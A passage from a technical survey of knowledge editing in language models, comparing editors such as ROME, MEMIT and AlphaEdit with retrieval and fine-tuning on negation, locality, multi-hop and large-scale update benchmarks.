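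Even AlphaEdit's edits rarely held when the prompt contained an argument for the old answer. Gu and colleagues had the unedited model write a passage supporting its original answer. With this passage in the prompt, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model.

An edited model can also state the new fact and then retract it in the same answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which the model then continues from the old fact. The paper's judge gives such an answer 0 out of 5.

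### What happens when the question contains "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, point out that the usual tests also lack questions about the edited subject to which the new answer would be wrong. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts come closest, but they are about other subjects.

One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After this edit, a model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues also inserted the statement that her mother language is *not* English, and tested the model again on the prompt with and without "not".

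They tested nine weight editors from the same family as ROME, including MEMIT, EMMET, PMET and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama 3 8B gave the target ("English" in this example) after MEMIT edits. Wiki-CounterFact and MQuAKE are two other sets of edits. A good editor would score high in the first and third columns of figures and low in the other two.

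| Benchmark | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The other eight editors did much the same. On zsRE, all nine gave the target between 83% and 89% of the time when an "is not" question ruled it out. Wiki-CounterFact is an exception, at 4% to 8%. Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on every dataset and that these wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-CounterFact, but their figures for "is not" questions contradict both claims.

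In a second test, the model had to label statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the target answer 98.2% of the time but labelled the statement true only 64.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. The scoring may slightly understate how well the edits worked, because it leaves out statements the model labelled true both before and after the edit but apparently keeps those it labelled true before and false afterwards.

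### Do these failures show that edits are shortcuts?

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which changing an image too slightly for people to notice makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. The attacker finds the easiest way to get the wrong label, which has nothing to do with pandas or gibbons. An editor also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, so Liu and colleagues suggest that it may link "Darrieux" directly to "English" and ignore the words in between.

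This is plausible, but the negation test doesn't establish it, mainly because Liu and colleagues report no results for unedited models on the "is not" questions. An unedited model might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the answer it learned in ordinary training. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that unedited models often misjudge negated text as containing false information, and that using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts helped only slightly. If models already handle "not" badly, an edited fact may fail the test for the same reason an unedited one would.

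The way these editors work also predicts much of the result. Their key for "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, so the edit supplies the same vector in both cases. Only later layers can take the "not" into account. When the edited statement contains "is not English", the value vector is still optimised to make "English" more likely, and nothing in the loss function makes the model treat the statement as a denial. This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that the edit promotes a word whenever the subject appears, but does not show that the edit works through a meaningless direction, as an adversarial image does.

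Some evidence suggests that edits do more than link two words. In Llama 3, most fact-checking verdicts on CounterFact changed, even though the required output was "True" and not "English". AlphaEdit's success in multiple choice also supports this. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited models nearly always avoided the target after "is not", which they would not do if the edit only linked two words. Liu and colleagues say only that edits are "likely" to rely on shortcuts. Asking the same questions about facts the model learned in training would be a fairer test.

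### Is locality measured properly?

Some of the same researchers found equally serious problems with locality. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that compare the edited model's answers with a fixed correct answer instead of with the model's own earlier behaviour. They checked 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions on unedited Llama 3 8B and found three faults:

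- The model's answer agreed with the dataset for only 33% of the questions, so most of them asked about facts it did not know.
- Even when it knew the fact, it produced the exact expected wording only 0.5% of the time.
- Under teacher forcing, it predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens for facts it knew and 37.6% for facts it didn't. Once a model sees "Massachusetts", it can predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

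Because of the third fault, the usual zsRE locality score hardly depends on the knowledge it is meant to measure. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong also hides smaller changes.

Their alternative needs no correct answers. For each unrelated question, they compare the model's predictions for the next token before and after editing. One measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which they do not present as new. The other is easier to interpret:

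top-k overlap = |S ∩ S′| / k

S and S′ are the sets of the k most likely tokens before and after the edit. If four of the five most likely tokens stay the same, the top-5 overlap is 80%.

To check the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight on protecting old facts, by a factor of 10,000. The usual comparison of two answers stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while top-1 overlap rose from 74.1% with the weakest protection to 95.4% with the strongest. The choice of measure also changes which editor looks best. The table gives results, in percent, for a single batch of 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B.

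| Editor | Reliability | Locality: token accuracy | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 38.6 | 100 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 92.3 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 71.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8 | 45.3 | 32.6 | 63.8 |
| AdaEdit | 92.7 | 48.0 | 13.8 | 43.6 |
| PMET | 93.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 | 42.2 |
| RLEdit | 71.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 | 15.1 |

AdaEdit has the best locality when measured by token accuracy, even beating the unedited model, but by top-1 overlap it changed the most likely next token for 86% of unrelated questions. AlphaEdit also looks slightly better than MEMIT on the old measure and clearly worse on the new ones. Across ten editors, the average rank correlation between the two datasets was only 0.10 for the old measures, compared with 0.82 for the new ones.

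The new measures are more sensitive, but not every change they detect is harmful. They cover only the first token of the answer, so they miss later errors, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They may also count a change of style as a loss of knowledge. After AdaEdit's edits, exact matches on zsRE's unrelated questions rose from 0.2% to 10.0%, probably because the model had learned to give a bare name instead of a full sentence. That change alone would replace the most likely first token. Judging free answers to unrelated questions that the model could answer before the edit would help to distinguish changes of style from lost knowledge.

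## Do edits reach the facts that follow from them?

Changing one fact usually means others should change too. Andrew Stanton, who directed *WALL-E*, works for Pixar, which is based in Emeryville, California. Suppose an edit makes Nintendo his employer instead. The model should then give Kyoto as his employer's location and Nintendo's chief executive as its head. It should also name Stanton when asked which film director works for Nintendo, but his date of birth should stay the same.

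After an edit to one fact, a model may also have to add, change or drop other facts to match the world after the edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

### RippleEdits

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers facts within two steps of the edit. Applied to Stanton, its six criteria would work like this:

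| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which film director works for Nintendo? | Andrew Stanton |
| Compositionality I | In which city is Stanton's employer based? | Kyoto |
| Compositionality II | Who employs the director of *WALL-E*? | Nintendo |
| Subject aliasing | Who employs Stanton (using his full name)? | Nintendo |
| Preservation | Who else employs Stanton? | Any other employer he already had |
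| Relation specificity | When was Stanton born? | The same date as before |

The edits consist of 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew.

Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38–66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. Including aliases raises these averages, because accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. The table gives the percentage scores for GPT-2 XL on four harder criteria.

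| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

The last column is the most worrying because GPT-2 XL had answered all of those questions correctly before the edit. Each editor therefore spoiled about six in ten of the other facts tested about the same subject. One reason is that ROME uses the same key for "Stanton" whether the question is about his employer or his birthday, so the edit adds its vector in both cases.

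On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model gave its original answer in only 20–27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer, with phrases such as "a mystery", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text. The edit had usually changed the model's answer about the connected fact, but not to the correct one.

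*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeats the test with 100 edits to popular subjects. Models that fill in masked words scored within or above the range of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, the number of edits that passed the initial check ranged from 18 to 99 across conditions, so the scores come from different sets of questions. The original comparison between editors has the same weakness.

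### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model is then asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator is headquartered in. The answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing.

Each question links two to four facts, at least one of which has changed. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. ChatGPT wrote three wordings of each question, and the model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. A second set uses real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new British prime minister.

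The table gives results for GPT-J in percent. In the "steps" columns, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The top row shows how often the unedited model gave the original answers.

| Editor | False facts: edits recalled | multi-hop | with steps | Real changes: multi-hop | with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
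| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The unedited model answered only 40.5% of the questions, although it could recall every fact they required, so 40% is a more realistic target than 100%. The edited models fell far short of that, with MEMIT's model recalling 96.2% of the edited facts but answering only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. ROME and MEMIT did no better when the edits reflected real changes. When Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for all 3,000 questions at once, MEMIT's score when the model wrote out its steps fell from 11.8% to 5.4%.

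### Why two-step questions fail

A model that answers a two-step question directly has to complete both steps as it processes the text through its layers. To name the city where Stanton's employer is based, it must retrieve "Nintendo" early enough for later layers to retrieve "Kyoto".

He, Chen and colleagues tested how this order affects ROME in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026). They edited GPT-J at different layers and asked it two-step questions from MQuAKE, using a prompt that discouraged written reasoning. The edited fact was the first step in 240 questions and the second step in 359. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "reworded" means the model was tested on the edited fact alone, in different words.

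| Layers edited | Edited fact first: reworded | two-step | Edited fact second: reworded | two-step | Two-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 31.6 |

No single layer suits edits to both the first and second steps of a two-step question. If the edited fact is the first step, an edit at layer 20 supplies "Nintendo" too late for the layers that would have turned it into "Kyoto". If it is the second step, as in "Who employs the director of *WALL-E*?", the model must first work out that the director is Stanton. By then, processing may already have passed layer 5, so an edit there has no effect. This is known as "hopping too late".

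Edits to later layers also generalise worse to rewordings. He and colleagues compared the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts, and found that their average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. This alone does not explain the two-step results, because the pattern remains after dividing each two-step score by the score for rewordings, which roughly removes the effect. Between layers 5 and 20, the adjusted score falls from 31% to 10% when the edited fact comes first and rises from 5% to 36% when it comes second.

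An edited model also overuses the new answer. Asked for the city where Stanton's employer is based, it may reply "Nintendo". To measure this, He and colleagues removed the first step's answer from the model's output and checked whether the model then gave the right answer. The first step's answer blocked 3.2% of otherwise correct answers in unedited GPT-J and 29.8% after an edit at layer 5. The old answer to an edited fact also remained among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases, so ROME seems to make the new fact outweigh the old one without erasing it.

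### Putting the fact in more places

Redundant Editing, a remedy proposed by He and colleagues, writes the same fact into several layers. It computes each layer's ROME edit separately on the original model, then combines the edited layers. Editing six layers raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%.

The whole gain comes from questions in which the edited fact is the second step, so the right answer is the edit's own target. A model that outputs "Nintendo" too readily will therefore get "Who employs the director of *WALL-E*?" right without reasoning. When the edited fact was the first step and the right answer was something else, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

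Other results strengthen this suspicion. On 100 CounterFact records, six-layer editing lowered locality from 76.3% to 17.0%, meaning that the model usually preferred the new answer even for neighbouring subjects. Fluency also fell, from 621 to 290. He et al. acknowledge the trade-off. To distinguish reasoning from overuse of the edited answer, they would need similar two-step questions for which that answer is wrong.

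Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how models take the two steps in *CaKE*. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the intermediate answer forms at the end of the phrase that describes it, then moves to the last token of the question, where later layers use it. When they replaced the intermediate answer at the last token with another, such as China in place of France, the final answer changed to match in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen.

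Editing does not cause every failure. Yao and colleagues examined questions that unedited Llama 3 got wrong even though it could recall both of the facts needed. In the worst group, they could detect the intermediate answer at the last token in only 17.7% of cases, compared with 67.8% when the model answered correctly. When the intermediate answer did appear, it was around layer 21 on average, compared with layer 13 when the model answered correctly.

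CaKE trains a small adapter (LoRA) across all layers on exercises that make the model use the new fact. For an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, one exercise describes three people wearing different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. Another assigns countries to pages of a book, and the model must find the page that shows this person's country. Because the colours and page numbers are invented, the exercises don't reveal the test answers.

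The table shows percent accuracy on MQuAKE. IFMET edits both early and late layers, and plain LoRA trains on the new fact without the exercises.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B, false facts: single facts | multi-hop | Llama 3 8B, real changes: multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, false facts: multi-hop | real changes: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
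| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 | 36.5 |
| IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 | 46.1 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 | 24.9 | 28.6 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 | 61.4 | 87.8 |

CaKE's lead over plain LoRA suggests that training a model to use a fact matters at least as much as which layers hold it. The lead was smaller on Llama 3 70B, where CaKE scored 65.4% on false facts and LoRA scored 53.2%, so the exercises may matter less for larger models. CaKE changed Llama 3 8B's scores on four general benchmarks by about a point or less. However, it requires another language model to write exercises for every edit.

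In one example, Yao and colleagues tested models on the capital of Eddie Mathews's country after an edit changed his citizenship from American to British. The model edited with CaKE gave the correct answer, London, but the one edited with MEMIT gave Moscow and the one edited with AlphaEdit gave Birmingham.

### Why edits do not work in reverse

ROME's edit to Stanton takes effect when the model processes the name "Stanton". The question "Which film director works for Nintendo?" does not contain his name, so the edited layer never receives his key. Even if Nintendo's key overlapped with Stanton's, the edit would not help, because the edit's value leads towards "Nintendo" when the answer should be "Stanton".

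Other weight editors that take their keys at the subject's last token have the same limitation. MALMEN takes its keys at the position where the answer begins, but the reversed question gives a different key there. The edit has also still trained the model to output "Nintendo".

Another edit with Nintendo as the subject would be a poor fix, because Nintendo has thousands of employees and making the model say "Stanton" whenever someone asks about them would do more harm than good. A complete update would also have to remove Stanton from the model's answers about Pixar's staff.

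There is little direct evidence on whether edits carry over to reversed questions. The logical generalisation category in RippleEdits includes relations that hold in both directions, such as sibling, but mixes them with other inferences. Yao and colleagues leave reversal to future work. Ren and colleagues include reversed questions in their portability score but do not report them separately. In their tests where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote free-form answers, single ROME edits had 80% reliability but only 9% portability.

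### Models that reason before answering

Writing out the steps should help with two-step questions. Once the model has written that Stanton works for Nintendo, it can find the city by answering an ordinary one-step question about Nintendo. In MQuAKE, writing out the steps raised ROME's score on false facts from 7.4% to 19.9% and MEND's score on real changes from 16.0% to 38.2%.

However, reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and often check their first answer. Ren and colleagues used zsRE facts to edit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1. Another language model judged the final answers. The scores are percentages.

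| Editor | One edit: reliability | generalisation | portability | Edits in sequence: reliability | generalisation | portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 18.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 8.9 | 46 | 35 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31 | 3 | 4.0 | 38 | 3 | 4.0 |
| WISE | 8 | 5 | 2.6 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

On the ordinary Llama 3.1 model, single edits had 80% reliability with ROME and 83% with AlphaEdit, about twice as high as on the reasoning model. Ren and colleagues stopped the reasoning model after 1,024 tokens, which might have cut some answers short. But the model reached 85% under the same limit when they put the new fact in the prompt, so the limit explains little of the difference. ROME's portability was twice as high on the reasoning model as on the ordinary one, which is consistent with the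 MQuAKE finding that writing out the steps helps.

Their examples show how reasoning can undo an edit. One edit named Dagobert, a Frankish king, as the father of Eteocles. The model began with "Dagobert?", then changed its answer to Clovis I. Eteocles is a figure from Greek myth whose father was Oedipus, so this does not look like the return to outdated knowledge that Ren and colleagues describe. The edit seems to have made the model treat Eteocles as a Frank, and the model then reasoned consistently from that.

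In another example, the edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. The model treated Hornax as the star's name and answered "Hercules". A third edit gave Kanye West a child named William Walker Scranton, and the model began discussing a film character called William Walker.

Editing can also destroy a model's ability to reason. The DeepSeek model averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits, and zero after 100. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, it still averaged 53.1%.

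### Reasoning about images

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that also take images, using edits that changed what the model should call the thing in a picture. It checked both whether the answer was right and whether the written reasoning relied on the new fact, and found three kinds of failure.

- **Structural collapse:** Vision-R1 normally writes its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE edits, it never produced this format correctly, and after GRACE edits it did so only 0.5% of the time.
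- **Cognitive dissonance:** The model sees that the picture contradicts the edit and rejects the edit. One edit identified the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the building and said so.
- **Shallow internalisation:** The edit works only for the original input. On Qwen2.5-VL, GRACE's success fell from 91.2% to 0.3% with a different photograph of the same subject.

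An edit can succeed even when the model's output format is wrong. Fine-tuned Vision-R1 never used the right format, but for 68.7% of new photographs that did not clash with the edit, it gave the new answer and based it on the edit.

Huang and colleagues saw cognitive dissonance most clearly when they put the new fact in the prompt. Vision-R1 followed that fact for 57.2% of new photographs that were compatible with it, but for only 10.8% of those that contradicted it. LLaVA-1.5, which does not reason before answering, followed it for 99.7% of the compatible photographs and 92.3% of the contradictory ones.

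CRANE looks up the relevant edit at run time and uses a model trained to follow edits even when they contradict the image. It followed the edit for 96.9% of images that contradicted it. Its reasoning also used the edited fact in 96.9% of multi-step questions with such images, but only 40.8% of the final answers were correct.

It is debatable whether a model should accept such edits at all. When an edit describes a famous Mexican library as an Oxford college, the model has good evidence for rejecting the false statement.

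### What should change after an edit?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the task is poorly defined. Editing is a form of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The right change depends on what else the agent believes, and the new fact alone often leaves several changes possible.

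Their example is learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the statement doesn't determine which. Similarly, after Stanton's move, he might live in Kyoto or work from California, and he might have left Pixar or be working for both companies. Cohen and colleagues introduce ripple effects with a similar case, in which Messi's change of football club may also change his country of residence. That is likely, but it does not follow from the edit.

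The consequences of an edit are harder to work out when the edit is false. If the moon were made of cheese, we would have to decide what the Apollo missions brought back, and nobody can list all the other consequences. Hase and colleagues still want editors to handle such cases, because an editor that can change a model's most basic beliefs should cope with ordinary corrections too. They also point out that an edit usually comes without a source or supporting evidence, which people would use to decide whether to believe it.

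Given these arguments, it is reasonable for a model not to know where Stanton lives after the edit, and for a reasoning model to doubt that Eteocles was the son of a Frankish king. But an editor meant to install the fact about Eteocles has still failed if the model doubts it.

An edited model should still be able to name the city where Stanton's employer is based. If he works for Nintendo and Nintendo is based in Kyoto, his employer is based in Kyoto, whatever else is true. The model should also answer correctly when asked whether Nintendo employs him, and it should give the same date of birth as before, since a new job doesn't change that. ROME and MEMIT correctly answered only 0.3% of MQuAKE's questions about real changes, and the strangeness of false facts cannot explain that result because those edits were true.

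Models can also draw many of these conclusions from the new fact alone when it is in the prompt, even where they fail to after a weight edit. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in LLaMA's prompt instead of editing it in with ROME, the average RippleEdits score was 29 points higher.

Hase and colleagues built a test in which the right response to an edit is known exactly. They trained a small language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so its edits generalised poorly.

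## When does editing beat retrieval or further training?

A model usually reasons better from a new fact in its prompt than from the same fact edited into its weights, as the RippleEdits comparison showed. One alternative to editing is therefore to store new facts as text, retrieve the relevant ones for each question and add them to the prompt. Another is to train the model further on the new facts. Both are simpler than most editing methods, and recent comparisons often favour them.

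### Keeping edits as text

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, propose selective contextual reasoning (SCR). It never changes the model and needs no training. For each question, it does the following:

1. A retriever finds the stored text most relevant to the question.
2. The language model judges whether that text really bears on the question.
3. If it does, the model answers with the text in its prompt. Otherwise, it sees only the question.

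SCR resembles SERAC, but it uses a retriever and the model's own judgement instead of a trained classifier, and the model itself instead of a second language model. If Messi changes clubs again, the user rewrites a sentence. When the model correctly rejects the text in step 2, its answer is the same as before any edits.

Ren and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT, PMET, AlphaEdit, MEND, WISE and GRACE. The models not trained to reason at length were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 14B and two versions of Llama 2. The models wrote free-form answers, which another language model judged. SCR outperformed every weight-editing method tested.

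This benchmark's authors include all three from the SCR paper, so it isn't an independent test. It also leaves out RLEdit, UltraEdit and StableEdit, which hold up better over long sequences of edits than most of the editors it includes.

AlphaEdit was the only weight editor to stay stable as edits accumulated. After the full zsRE sequence on Llama 3.1 8B, its reliability was 69.49% and its generalisation 55.50%, but its portability was only 8.58%. Its locality of 8.38% may look worse than it is, because the measure seems to count correct answers rather than unchanged ones. The reasoning model in the same study scored only 15.5% for locality before any edits. On that reasoning model, portability was 45.3% with SCR and 7.6% with AlphaEdit, so having the text available helped a great deal but still left more than half of the connected questions wrong.

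Ren and colleagues also tested edits that describe whole events, each with several questions and answers about different people, places and attributes. Most weight editors did badly after a single event and failed almost completely over a sequence. AlphaEdit's scores also fell sharply, while SCR had the best results in nearly every setting. Ren and colleagues attribute the weight editors' poor results to the difficulty of capturing relations between entities by changing weights. Shared keys may also contribute in editors like AlphaEdit.

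SCR's drawback is that it answers more slowly. Ren and colleagues measured the time to make an edit and the time to generate 50 tokens, relative to the unedited model. Storing text was quick, and edits took longer the further a method moved from text towards embeddings, hidden states and weights. Weight editors did not slow answers, whereas SCR had to search its store and process a longer prompt. No method did well on both measures, though UltraEdit, which edits much faster than AlphaEdit, might have come close.

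### Half a million changes to Wikidata

Sequences of a few hundred edits are too short to show how these approaches compare over months of updates. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit to make that comparison in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared successive snapshots of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and extracted the facts that had changed or appeared between them. They removed ambiguous cases, such as relations with several right answers, and used GPT-3.5 to turn the rest into questions.

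The resulting dataset has 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight intervals. For each edit, the team added a reworded question, a version in the voice of a character such as a pirate or detective, and a question about a similar fact that should not change. They also linked some pairs of changed facts into two-step questions. For example, the podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, so a question can ask who makes the product that gave the podcast its name.

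Wikidata changes when someone fills a gap or corrects an error, as well as when something new happens. One edit, for example, concerns the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. Many of these edits therefore add facts that the model never knew. Before any updates, models failed on about 82% of the questions.

Thede and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their retrieval system stored each question with its answer and added the two most similar stored pairs to the prompt. For continued training, they trained a small LoRA adapter for ten passes over each interval's edits. A variant called LoRA-Merge also averaged the adapter's weights across intervals.

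The weight editors ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer, but on Llama 2 7B its accuracy fell to about the unedited model's level within 10,000 edits. Plain LoRA training did better for roughly the first 100,000 edits, then declined until it was no better, and sometimes worse, than the unedited model. LoRA-Merge started more slowly but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 edits, with little forgetting.

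Retrieval did best overall. Its accuracy on the edited questions was nearly perfect, as expected, because the store contained those exact questions. More impressively, it correctly answered 78.6% of reworded questions and 66.2% of those in a character's voice. Answering took at most twice as long, even with all the edits stored. However, although the weights never changed, accuracy on older rewordings fell as the store grew, because newer entries increasingly displaced the right ones.

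Retrieval barely helped with two-step questions. The question about the podcast never mentions the iPod, so a search based on its wording can easily miss the second fact. The system found both facts for only 10% of these questions. Even when it found both, the models answered little better than with the first fact alone.

Thede and colleagues conclude that current editors are unsuitable for updates on this scale. That was fair for the methods they tested, but StableEdit later remained stable over about 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits and generalised to 63–68% of rewordings. This is still below the 78.6% that Thede and colleagues report for retrieval, although the comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ.

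### Why fine-tuning looked so weak

Fine-tuning has usually been a weak baseline in editing papers. In an early exception, *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained only on the tokens of the new answer and added further examples to each edited question. With these changes, fine-tuning matched or beat specialised editors on large batches.

In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem with how earlier papers had run the fine-tuning baseline. Researchers had trained the model on one fact until it was learned, then moved to the next and never returned. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training, as opposed to ordinary breadth-first training, which passes through the whole dataset several times in small batches.

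The two conflicting edits from earlier sections show why returning helps. The first has the key (1, 0) and should raise the output to 1, while the second has the key (1, 1) and should lower it to −1. Suppose each step makes the smallest weight change that satisfies one edit, and training alternates between them:

- **First pass:** the weights end at (0, −1), so the first edit's output is 0 and the edit is lost.
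- **Second pass:** they end at (0.5, −1.5), and its output is 0.5.
- **Third pass:** they end at (0.75, −1.75), and its output is 0.75.

The second edit is correct at the end of every pass. With more passes, the weights approach (1, −2), which satisfies both edits. Depth-first training stops after the first pass.

Yang and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama 3 8B. They divided 1,000 zsRE edits into five groups and trained with FT-M. After depth-first training, success rates from the first group to the last were 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%. After five breadth-first passes, every group succeeded at least 97% of the time.

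Across three models, changing only the order raised reliability on zsRE from 41–75% to over 99% for FT-M, and from under 4% to about 90% for AdaLoRA, a form of LoRA. It did not make FT-L, which trains only on the last token of the answer, reliable. The change also didn't fully protect the models' general abilities. Yang and colleagues improved these by averaging the gradients over larger batches, although generalisation fell somewhat.

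They then looked for the best place to train, testing 160 combinations of layer and component in Llama 3 alone. Nearly all gave almost perfect reliability, which is more evidence against the idea that an edit must go where the model stores the fact. The choice of location mattered more for generalisation and general ability. For Llama 3 they chose the second linear layer of the feed-forward block in layer 22.

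The resulting method is LocFT-BF. The table gives its results after 3,000 zsRE edits, with models answering freely. Each cell shows reliability, generalisation and the average score on five general benchmarks, in percent.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
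| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

LocFT-BF took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per edit in these tests, about as long as RLEdit. Its generalisation was much weaker on CounterFact, at 12–40%. Yang and colleagues also applied 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model than editing papers usually test. Reliability was 99.8% and generalisation was 57.6%, while the general score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

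Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 7B lost general ability quickly after 20,000 edits with RLEdit or UltraEdit. Their tests included translation and written arithmetic, which may partly explain why the result conflicts with the stability reported in the UltraEdit and StableEdit papers.

The comparison favours LocFT-BF in one respect, because it trains on all the edits together and revisits them, while a sequential editor handles each batch once. For edits that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each one to the collection and training again. At 0.27 seconds per edit, one round on 3,000 edits takes under 14 minutes. If each round took longer as the collection grew, retraining after every edit would take about 14 days in total. Retraining after every 100 edits would take about three and a half hours.

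In WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues trained LoRA without this repetition. Training was breadth-first within each interval but did not return to earlier intervals, and the model eventually forgot them. Yang and colleagues' main comparison does not test portability, so a reliability of 99% doesn't show whether the model can reason with what it has learned.

### Training on articles about events

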